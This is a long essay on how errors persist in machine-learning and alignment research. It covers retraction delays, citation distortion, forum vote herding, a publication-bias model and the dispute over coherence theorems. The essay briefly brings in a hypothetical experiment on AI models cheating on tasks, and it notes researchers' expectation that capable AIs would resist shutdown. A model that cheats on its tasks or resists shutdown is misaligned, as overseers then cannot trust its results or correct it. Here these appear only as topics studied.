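One striking example is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing a document as a list of numbers. The paper, by Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov, has nearly 14,000 citations. Mikolov has publicly stated that Le's results in it were not reproducible. As a co-author, he was well placed to identify the problem, but his statements are scattered across internet comments, and almost nothing links the paper to them. Edward Raff and Andrew Farris pieced the story together in 2023.

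A formal critique doesn't necessarily get much more attention. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper that adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give the wrong answer, exploit real patterns in the data and are not simply bugs. Preetum Nakkiran replied with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too" in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal. The reply has about 2% as many citations as the original.

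That figure is less damning than it sounds, because many people cite a well-known paper for its general topic or methods and have no need to mention a dispute about its interpretation. The disputed claim was also debatable rather than plainly wrong, so there was no correction that everybody should have cited. A better measure would be how many of the papers that rely on the disputed claim also mention the reply. Still, someone who follows citations from one paper to the next will rarely find the critique.

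ICLR lets the public comment on submissions through OpenReview. Schaeffer reported there that a 2025 submission had left out contradictory evidence on purpose. According to the team, the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, rejected the submission but was overruled, and the conference highlighted the paper as a "Spotlight". The team concedes that its anecdotes probably have another side, and its own members wrote the refutations in several of the disputes it cites. It says it relies on anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques after publication.

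The diagnosis doesn't fit some neighbouring venues. The ACL Anthology, which hosts the papers of the main conferences on language processing, describes a full set of correction procedures in *Requesting Corrections* (2025). Authors can submit an erratum or a revised paper, and the paper's page then links to both the original and the correction. If the Anthology retracts a paper, it stamps "RETRACTED" on every page of the PDF, strikes through the title and abstract, and stops supplying a ready-made citation. Its staff warn that they can't control what search engines and other users do with these changes. They also can't regenerate the full conference volumes, which still contain the uncorrected papers.

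Even ICML has more of a correction mechanism than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. Its papers appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, and according to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, authors can fix a mistake in a PDF if the volume's editor agrees. They submit the change through GitHub, a site that records edits to files. However, the instructions don't ask for a notice on the paper's own page, and few readers of a PDF would think to look on GitHub. The process also depends on an author being willing to submit the correction.

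After the 2025 NeurIPS conference, an outside analysis found at least 53 accepted papers that cited nonexistent works, apparently because the authors had used language models. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, quotes the board's response that the contents of the papers "are not necessarily invalidated". That is true, and a fake reference may well have been introduced while an author was fixing the formatting. But this was an easy case for correction, because these were plain errors in identifiable papers and anyone could confirm them with a search. The board promised to keep improving its review process, but its statement did not commit it to corrections or retractions.

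### How quickly journals retract papers

Journal editors can retract a paper when its author refuses, a power that arXiv seldom uses and the big machine-learning conferences generally lack. How well this works varies widely. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026, using the Retraction Watch database.

| Publisher | Retractions | Retractions per 10,000 publications | Median delay after publication |
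|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 days |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 days |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 days |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 days |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 days |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.8 | 651 days |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.5 | 758 days |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.5 | 818 days |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 days |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 days |

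At most of these publishers, retraction typically comes one to three years after publication, and at PLoS it takes more than four. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), an older analysis of articles from 1980 to 2014, found a median of two years. It also found that the delay had shortened greatly in recent years, though part of that drop could be an illusion if some recent papers had yet to be retracted. Both studies cover only retracted papers, so they leave out faulty papers that nobody reported.

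IEEE's 41 days look impressive, and over 98% of its retractions are of conference papers, which shows that a publisher can retract such papers in bulk. The big machine-learning conferences therefore lack a corrective process because of how people chose to organise them, not because conferences can't have one. But the database labels 9,526 of IEEE's retractions as having a notice with little or no information. Readers of these notices learn that they shouldn't rely on the paper but not why, so anyone who has built on one part of it can't tell whether that part is sound.

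ACM, one of the main publishers in computer science, is at the other extreme and describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Its first recorded retraction dates from 2020, although its digital library goes back to 1997. Of its 354 retractions, 347 came in a single quarter of 2021, after the discovery of corrupted peer review at two conferences. ACM has more than 600,000 publications in the comparison, and it is hard to believe that only seven others deserved retraction. It also keeps works it has removed from public view in a "dark archive" that outsiders can't check.

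The most common reason for retraction across the ten publishers is a problem with results or conclusions, which 39% of the notices cite. More than half of those notices come from Hindawi, which retracted papers en masse after its new owner, Wiley, investigated paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts). Much of what journals remove through retraction is therefore fraud rather than ordinary scientific error. We can learn less from these retractions about how journals would treat an honest researcher with a faulty script, which is closer to the usual problem in alignment.

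### Whether readers hear about a retraction

Wikipedia is a good place to test this because volunteers maintain it, it keeps every past revision, and its editors can check whether a journal has retracted a paper. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English site. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% after it without mentioning it. Only the remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

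The citations that needed repair lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a visible warning. Shi and colleagues didn't count a label in the reference list as a repair, since many readers never look there. This standard is strict but reasonable. They also estimated, by a rougher method, that articles citing retracted papers without a warning in the text had received more than 250 million page views by October 2024, though most of those readers presumably never reached the sentence containing the citation.

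Automatic alerts seem to help, since Wikipedia editors repaired citations of retracted papers faster when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. The program can find these citations because retractions are formal events that a database can list, with a date and a permanent identifier for the paper. No similar program could check alignment posts today, because notes at the top of a post and objections in the comments have no standard form.

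Wikipedia's editors were slower to deal with a retracted paper that other academics had cited often, perhaps because they hesitated to challenge an apparent authority. They were faster with papers that had attracted more attention on Twitter before retraction, though this difference shrank over time. These findings don't establish what caused the delays, and Wikipedia's editors may behave differently from researchers. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a well-known mistake will be corrected just because many people see it.

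Researchers also keep citing retracted work. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) includes a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such late citation per paper, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 in total. Some of the citing works may have been discussing the retraction itself, so 53% is an upper limit on the share of these papers that still misled someone who cited them. The one-year gap does exclude most cases in which the citing paper was already in press at the time of the retraction.

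Journals are clearly better than forums, preprint servers and most conferences at attaching corrections to papers. If the cheating experiment had appeared in a good journal, the student could have written to an editor with the authority to demand the logs and to publish a notice over the author's objections. The notice would have stayed with the paper permanently, and indexes could have picked it up. The error would have been no easier to detect, since a referee would probably not have opened the logs either. Judging by delays at most large publishers, the notice might then have taken another year or two to appear, whereas a forum comment takes minutes.

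Even then, the notice would do little to help the engineer, who saw the 8% in another publication that the journal's editor cannot change.

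## How a repeated claim comes to be treated as established

The 8% figure passed from the post to the survey to the paper that the engineer read. Each retelling moved it further from the logs but probably made it look better supported. A claim becomes accepted when a community relies on it without going back to the evidence. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* treats this as a separate step from publication, and a more important one. A false result does little harm unless the field accepts it, in which case it can misdirect grants and practical decisions for years. One of the paper's examples is the mistaken belief about the role of stress in causing ulcers.

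The best evidence on how repeated claims come to be treated as established comes from a study of medical citations, a mathematical model of science, and an experiment with votes on a news site. None of the three concerns alignment. The mechanisms they describe could well operate in alignment forum posts and preprints, but none of this work estimates how often they do.

### Qualifications dropped in retelling

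Suppose a post reports that warnings cut the rate of cheating from 40% to 8%, and makes clear that this result comes from one model and one set of tasks. A survey with room for only one line on the result says "warnings cut cheating by 80%". A lecturer's slide based on the survey then says that models obey explicit prohibitions. Each version is a passable summary of the one before, but nobody tested the general claim on the slide.

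Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed this kind of change through a whole literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the PubMed index for every English-language paper that addressed the claim up to October 2007, and found 242, which cited one another 675 times on this point. Greenberg then recorded what each paper asserted and whether the papers it cited supported the assertion. A colleague checked these records for 17% of the papers.

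Part of the belief was that the protein appears before other damage. One paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it and stated as fact that they come first. Greenberg calls this "citation transmutation", the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Of the 37 citations given for the claim about timing, nine were to papers that didn't mention timing.

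Careless citation is common in other fields too. According to *MyCites*, Todd and colleagues examined 306 citations in ecology and found that 7.2% did not support the claim at all, while in another 11.1% the cited article was open to other readings. If each citation had an independent 7.2% chance of not supporting its claim, about one in five chains of three citations would contain at least one that didn't.

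Sometimes the qualification is missing from the paper's own abstract, before anyone else repeats the result. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, though the researchers tested only particular models. The odds of such a claim also seem to be rising by about 23% a year.

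Those papers are from outside alignment, and the little evidence about alignment papers is more encouraging. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie read ten alignment papers and judged that nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. Ten papers judged by one person can't establish much, but if the pattern holds, the original authors usually include the caveats, which are lost later when someone summarizes the work in a survey or on a slide.

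### Many citations that trace to one source

In Greenberg's network, 63% of citation chains ran through one review article, and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group. The reviews contained no new data. Someone who read ten later papers could easily have mistaken what was mostly one group's opinion of a few experiments for ten pieces of evidence.

Between 1996 and 2007, supporting citations grew sevenfold, and chains of supporting citations grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The second figure overstates the growth of the belief, because one new citation to a popular review adds every chain that already runs through that review. Still, it illustrates how a literature can expand enormously around the same few results.

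Something similar may have happened with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive. The EA Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argued that few people who report a date have worked it out themselves. It raised the suspicion that everyone was updating on everyone else's forecast as if it were independent, when all the forecasts derived from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

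A commenter described trying to trace one such claim in 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain threshold and, when asked why, said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. So a claim with a single source may well be true, but hearing it from a dozen people who rely on that source doesn't provide a dozen separate reasons to believe it.

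### Critiques that few people cite

Only ten papers in Greenberg's network contained the data most directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Many of the citations to the supporting papers came from the same laboratory's later work.

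The critical papers came from three independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Nobody published a rebuttal of these results. The laboratory behind the four supporting papers had also written two of the critical ones, and it never cited one of those two again.

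Greenberg tested whether this neglect could explain the claim's standing by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, on a measure similar to those search engines use to rank web pages. This is good evidence that selective citation was enough to produce the imbalance. Greenberg did no laboratory work on the claim about muscles, so the result isn't evidence that the claim is false.

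The case also looks extreme. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, which covers the plastics chemical bisphenol A, found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that didn't. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* is a closer match. It describes a network built from the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. Only two papers in the network cited an article questioning whether the operation works. In machine learning, Nakkiran's reply in Distill has about 2% as many citations as the paper it answered.

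One reason for the gap may be innocent. Greenberg suggests that a negative result leaves little more to write about, whereas a positive result can lead to animal models, reviews and grant proposals, all of which cite it. Similarly, a student who believes the 8% figure could base a thesis on it, but one who finds the bug in the cheating script has only a short post to write.

### Early votes

On a forum, a claim's spread also depends on its score, and a score can depend partly on chance. Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral tested this in an experiment published in Science in 2013. For five months they randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news site similar to Reddit, covering 101,281 comments according to MIT News. The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if the researchers had left it alone, and these comments ended with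 scores 25% higher on average.

Random assignment makes the result convincing. Good comments attract both early and late votes, so a correlation between the two would not show that early votes influence later ones. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, added that the fake votes didn't seem to attract a different type of voter, and that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because some people added downvotes of their own while others responded with upvotes, and the two cancelled out.

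The team found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none in economics, IT, general news or "fun". It is unclear which of these topics an argument about AI alignment most resembles. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, pointed out that LessWrong sorts comments by popularity, while the site in the study did not. Sorting could make the effect larger.

In a second experiment, a program written by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014 and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. They also ran a version for comments. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that an upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but produced no herding on comments.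 A downvote lowered the final score of comments by 37%, whereas Muchnik's team had found that other users made up the loss.

Both experiments show that one arbitrary vote can matter, but their results differ on which votes matter for comments. This difference is important because most corrections on a forum are comments. If the Reddit result applies, an admirer of the cheating post could push an accurate correction well down the page with one early downvote. If the earlier result applies, other readers would probably offset that downvote.

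Neither experiment measured whether anyone believed what they upvoted. A high score helps establish a claim mostly by putting it in front of more people who might repeat it.

### Known authors

Readers also judge a claim by who makes it. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* examined research on whether indoor pools contribute to childhood asthma. Five of the six researchers most cited by others worked in the same group, and 76% of the papers that could have cited its leader's 2003 article did so. The bisphenol A study concluded that authority-related factors seemed to drive how knowledge of the subject developed more than the best available evidence did.

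Some of this is sensible, because a group that did the first studies and most of the later ones should have many citations. Neither network shows whether a group's authority is deserved. Deference is also unavoidable, because the engineer can't rerun every experiment that bears on a product, and trusting a researcher with a good record is better than trusting one chosen at random.

The timelines post led to a survey in October 2022, which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. They most often said that they deferred to themselves or to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report forecasting AI progress. Both answers were at least twice as common as any other. The survey is weak evidence of how much people defer, because the respondents chose to take part and, as one reader pointed out, people like to say that they have their own view. But it does suggest that much of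 the deference goes to a few people.

People can defer to others without noticing it. A commenter under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* described hearing someone say that AI is a certain number of years away and give technical reasons. The listener may think they have weighed the reasons when they have only used them as an excuse to adopt the speaker's conclusion. They may also not hear the counterarguments, because the speaker may not know them or may not mention them. On this account, some people who said they deferred to themselves had borrowed their views from others.

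Some forum users try to counteract this. One participant in the EA Forum discussion of *Broad timelines* usually states probabilities close to their own view before adjusting for what others think, "to avoid deference cascades". They admitted that their own view is hard to separate from other people's, since it came from talking to many people.

### Memorable names

If someone calls the result of the cheating experiment "the warning effect", other researchers can ask how large the warning effect is in bigger models, and in asking they assume that it exists. The name is easy to repeat, but it leaves out the model, the tasks and the possibility that the script was faulty.

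Of all the mechanisms here, naming a hypothesis has the least evidence behind it. There seems to be no experiment on whether a name makes people more likely to believe a hypothesis. The closest documented evidence is what Greenberg calls "title invention", in which a paper's title reports an experimental result that the paper doesn't contain. In alignment, the phrase "coherence theorems" may have made a much looser claim about how capable agents will behave seem as certain as a proof.

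### When publishing more results makes a false belief stronger

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show that further testing can help establish a false claim as fact instead of exposing it. The core of the model needs only three quantities.

Let a be the probability that a test supports a false claim, and b the probability that a test goes against a true one. Authors always publish positive results, which support the claim, and publish each negative result with probability p. Readers know a and b and reason correctly from the results they see, but don't realise that any are missing.

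A true claim passes a test with probability 1−b and a false one with probability a. A positive result therefore multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by (1−b)/a, and a negative result divides them by (1−a)/b. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.2, these factors are 16 and 4.75.

If a false claim is tested 100 times, about five tests come out positive by chance. Publishing all five multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by roughly a million. If authors also publish five of the 95 negative results, readers who began undecided end up believing the claim at odds of about 430 to 1. If authors publish nine negative results, those readers end up roughly where they started. If authors publish twelve, seven more than in the first case, the odds are about 126 to 1 against the claim.

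The general threshold is easiest to find with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. Each test of a false claim adds ln((1−b)/a) to the log odds with probability a. It subtracts ln((1−a)/b) with probability (1−a)p, because a negative result counts only if someone publishes it. The average change per test is therefore

a · ln((1−b)/a) − (1−a) · p · ln((1−a)/b)

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives

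p = a · ln((1−b)/a) / ((1−a) · ln((1−a)/b))

Below this value of p, belief in the false claim tends to rise as researchers do more tests. The threshold is about 9% with a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, and 25% with a = 0.2.

The calculation so far assumes that readers know how reliable the tests are. In practice, the chance of a false positive, a, may be much higher than they think because of selective analysis, weak controls or a bug like the one in the cheating script. To allow for this, the calculation uses the actual value of a for how often positive results occur and the value readers assume for how much each result changes their belief. The table keeps b at 0.2.

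| Actual chance that a test supports a false claim | Chance that readers assume | Share of negative results that authors must publish |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% | 42% |
| 25% | 5% | 59% |
| 40% | 5% | More than 100% |

If readers treat each positive result as strong evidence for a claim when it is hardly evidence at all, their belief in the claim rises even if authors publish everything.

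Nissen and colleagues calculate the average change per published result instead of per test, but the two averages reach zero at the same value of p. In their full model, the community accepts the claim and stops testing it once belief passes a set level, such as 99.9%, and rejects the claim if belief falls below a matching level. With a = 0.05, b = 0.4 and strict standards, they report that a false claim will probably be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The formula above gives a lower figure, 15%, for the same error rates because it marks where the average change in belief switches direction. Slightly above that point, a lucky run of positive results can still get a false claim accepted.

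Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help if too few negative results are published. In the model, with a false-positive rate of 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results published, stricter standards made false claims more likely to be accepted. False claims were rejected mainly by luck, and a longer series of tests reduces the role of luck. True claims were nearly always accepted, so the danger from unpublished negative results is mostly that a field will accept false claims.

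### How well the model describes a forum

The model fits the cheating experiment fairly well. Other teams could try the warning on their own AI models, and a team that found no benefit might not write up the result. If most such teams wrote nothing, the published record would look much like the one in the example with 100 tests.

The model fits arguments less well. The nearest equivalent to a test is a competent reader looking for a flaw, and a becomes the chance that the reader finds a bad argument convincing. Nobody knows this number. It may be tiny for a short proof, but it could easily be 40% for an argument about how future AI systems will behave. The model also requires tests to be independent, and readers' attempts aren't. If twenty people with the same background read the same post, they are likely to miss the same hidden assumption, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than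 twenty separate tests.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose readers see each positive result three times, in a post, a survey and a talk, and count it as three tests. If negative results aren't repeated as often, and in Greenberg's network they weren't, the formula's threshold triples from 9% to 28%.

The model also assumes that testing continues until the community accepts or rejects the claim. Nissen and colleagues were describing modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, and they acknowledge that researchers may abandon a claim before it is settled. Many alignment claims probably rest on far fewer tests. In the model, people's initial beliefs usually matter little, but they matter a lot when tests are unreliable and the community accepts a claim on little evidence. Forum arguments by respected authors seem worryingly close to this case, since readers are inclined to believe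 them from the start and may make only a few serious attempts to refute them.

Real claims can also change, unlike those in the model. An author who meets a good objection may retreat to a narrower claim, leaving nothing for the community to reject. Claims also depend on one another, so an accepted falsehood can start to conflict with other results until someone has to re-examine it. Nissen and colleagues think this helps science correct such errors. There is no obvious reason it wouldn't also help in alignment, though arguments about systems that don't exist yet have fewer results to conflict with.

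### Open comments may publish more objections

The best defence of forums within this model is that they probably publish a much larger share of negative results (a higher p) than journals do. To publish a negative result in a journal, a researcher usually has to write a whole paper and find an editor who wants it. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US regulator. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials as negative, and had published another five of the negative trials as if they were positive.

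By itself a rate of 12.5% would be just above the 9% threshold. The five recast trials do more damage than the unpublished ones, though. If about a fifth of negative results turn into positive ones, a false-positive rate of 5% becomes about 25%, and the threshold rises to roughly 59%. (This borrows only the publication rates, and implies nothing about whether antidepressants work.)

An objection on LessWrong takes perhaps ten minutes to write and needs nobody's permission. If half of the readers who spotted a flaw said so, p would be 50%, well above most of the thresholds in the table. Objections could even be over-represented among written responses, because people who agree with a post often just upvote it, while people who disagree have a reason to comment. This would favour forums further, since only the ratio between the two publication rates matters in the model.

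Critics may also become more vocal as a claim becomes more popular, since refuting something that everyone believes is more interesting. Nissen and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the chance of publishing a negative result rises in step with belief in the claim, and false claims became established much less often. Even if nobody published negative results about a claim that nobody believed, belief in a false claim with a 9% threshold would begin to fall as soon as it passed 9%. Deference would have the opposite effect if people became more reluctant to object as a claim gained prominent supporters.

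There are two reasons to doubt that p is so high on forums. First, comments make it easy to publish an objection to an argument, but they don't make it any easier to run an experiment or write up one that failed. Nissen and colleagues note that preprint servers could make negative results visible, but researchers would still get little credit for the work. Second, a result counts in the model only if readers see it. If half of the people who find a flaw post it, but only one reader in six reads their comments, the effective rate is about 8%, which is back below the lowest threshold in the table.

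It would take data on unspoken objections to settle this, and there don't seem to be any for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

### Studies of alignment itself

There is little direct evidence on citation and deference within alignment. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to break a system) of its central claim. The statistical upper limit on the true rate of such citations was 28%. Navaie takes this as a sign that independent checking is rare in the field. But a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. A fairer test would search for replications published in the several years after each paper.

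*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers, a suitable scale for studying how repeated claims become accepted. But it studied co-authorship because its authors considered citations a noisy signal of influence. It can therefore show that two communities rarely collaborate, but not whether one of them keeps citing a claim after someone has refuted it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is closer to the subject. It describes qualitatively how ideas develop and spread in the field through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but doesn't measure what is lost as they spread.

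Nobody seems to have traced an alignment claim through its citations as Greenberg did for β amyloid. Someone would have to choose one claim, collect every post and paper that states it, and check whether each cited source supports it. Links between forum posts would make part of the work easy, but posts that repeat the claim without linking to anything would be hard to handle because they can't be traced back to a source.

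## The dispute over coherence theorems

For about fifteen years, people writing about alignment cited a group of mathematical results as proof that an agent will sometimes make choices that are worse by its own standards unless it behaves as if it were maximising a quantity called expected utility. The results don't prove this claim. If it were true, a highly capable AI would presumably avoid such choices and would therefore maximise expected utility. Many researchers expect an AI like that to gather resources and resist shutdown.

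Anyone could have checked this claim by looking up the theorems, whereas the bug in the cheating experiment was hidden in logs that few people could see.

### What the claim means

An agent's preferences are its rankings of the options it might face. They are complete if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of someone who values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. They can trade an apple for a coin flip that gives them an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than 1, so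 they should give up the apple. Theorists say that people "can be represented as" maximising expected utility if their choices match what such calculations would recommend for some set of numbers, even if they never do the calculations.

The usual argument for the claim starts with a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent loses something and gains nothing. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. When they are about to get a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to switch to pineapple. They then accept a free switch to onion, and another to mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. This is a dominated strategy, because another available strategy (refusing every trade) was better in one respect and worse in none.

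Few people in the dispute defend circular preferences. The much broader claim is that every agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is open to some loss of this kind.

### How the claim spread

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, traced the claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro promised to derive the standard expected utility theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In a later paper, "The Basic AI Drives", he said that theorem showed that a system either maximises expected utility or has vulnerabilities that waste its resources.

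Yudkowsky's essay made the idea vivid and gave it more mathematical authority. It describes "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility, and states that failing to fit the formula "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". In a more careful footnote, Yudkowsky calls the essay's demonstrations intuitive arguments "that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not theorems. Yudkowsky refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, and admits not knowing how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

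People who later recommended the essay left out the footnote's caution. When users nominated it for LessWrong's 2019 Review, one called it the canonical reference on the subject. Another had cited it "quite a few times" because it presented expected utility as "a mathematical inevitability" for anyone who wants to avoid guaranteed losses. This closely resembles what Greenberg found in the β amyloid literature, where a hypothesis came to be accepted as fact through citation alone.

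Introductory pages repeated the claim too. In 2021 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, published *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* The page says that anyone whose preferences don't fit expected utility can be manipulated into giving up things they value for no gain. It carries a warning that it is an initial version and may not represent the best available understanding.

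Thornley collected quotations from fourteen papers, posts and talks that made the claim or something close to it. One is from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which is among the best-known criticisms of how alignment researchers used the theorems. Shah repeated the claim but disputed what it implies about AI risk.

### What the theorems prove

The best-known of the cited results is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It applies to preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

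- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

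The theorem implies that an agent that violates an axiom can't be represented as maximising expected utility. It isn't about losses or dominated strategies, so it doesn't establish whether the agent will ever lose anything as a result. Thornley examined the other cited results in the same way.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | The four axioms, with known probabilities | The agent can be represented as maximising expected utility |
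| Savage | A longer set of axioms, including completeness | The same, with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another set of axioms about preferences | Another representation as expected utility |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | Beliefs that break the rules of probability lead to a guaranteed loss |
| Cox | Degrees of belief meet certain consistency conditions | The beliefs are equivalent to probabilities |
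| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities |

The first three results don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with domination, but it applies only to an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent must have such preferences to avoid losses.

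Anyone who compared the general claim with Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page on the site for which Yudkowsky wrote the essay, could have noticed the gap. The page lists completeness as a condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a "quantitative utility function on outcomes" as one of the assumptions of Wald's theorem.

If every violation of a von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom exposed an agent to a money pump, the theorem would imply that any agent immune to money pumps can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Omohundro attempted an argument like this, but according to Thornley he overlooked both completeness and continuity. The pizza example rules out circular preferences, but that isn't enough to establish transitivity, because someone could prefer A to B and B to C yet have no ranking of A and C.

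The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book. One of the axioms is that the agent's preferences are complete, and his arguments for the other three assume it.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. Many people would still have no preference, because a dollar is trivial compared with the difference between an egg and an album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences and can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

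The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has no preference between either of them and the album (B). It starts with A+. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may well accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept that too. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, and would have done better to refuse both. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it.

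But the agent's preferences never required it to make either trade. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it refuses A and keeps the album, so it can't lose the dollar this way. It still has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so its preferences are as incomplete as before.

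Thornley proves that the rule will never force the agent to take something it likes less, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has given up A+, and the rule now prevents it from choosing A, so it must take B. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred A to B. Since it prefers A+ to A, by transitivity it would also prefer A+ to B. Everything it could get by giving up A+ would then be worse than A+, and an agent that could see this coming would have kept A+.

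Gustafsson argues against rules like this one on the grounds that whether a choice is rational should depend only on what the agent can still get. On this view, swapping the album for the egg is not irrational once A+ is out of reach. The irrational step must therefore have come earlier, and Gustafsson uses this to build a pump that agents with incomplete preferences can't escape. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas alignment researchers want to predict what an AI will do. To make that prediction, they would also have to assume that capable AIs ignore the options they have turned down, and an AI has a good reason not to ignore them if remembering them prevents losses.

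### How well the rule holds up

Thornley made concessions in response to some of the objections in the comments. In one objection, an agent turns down a safe option X for a promising gamble. The gamble goes badly, and someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X, which is still much better than what it has. Thornley's rule would make the agent refuse the offer. Thornley accepted this and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about how its gambles turned out.

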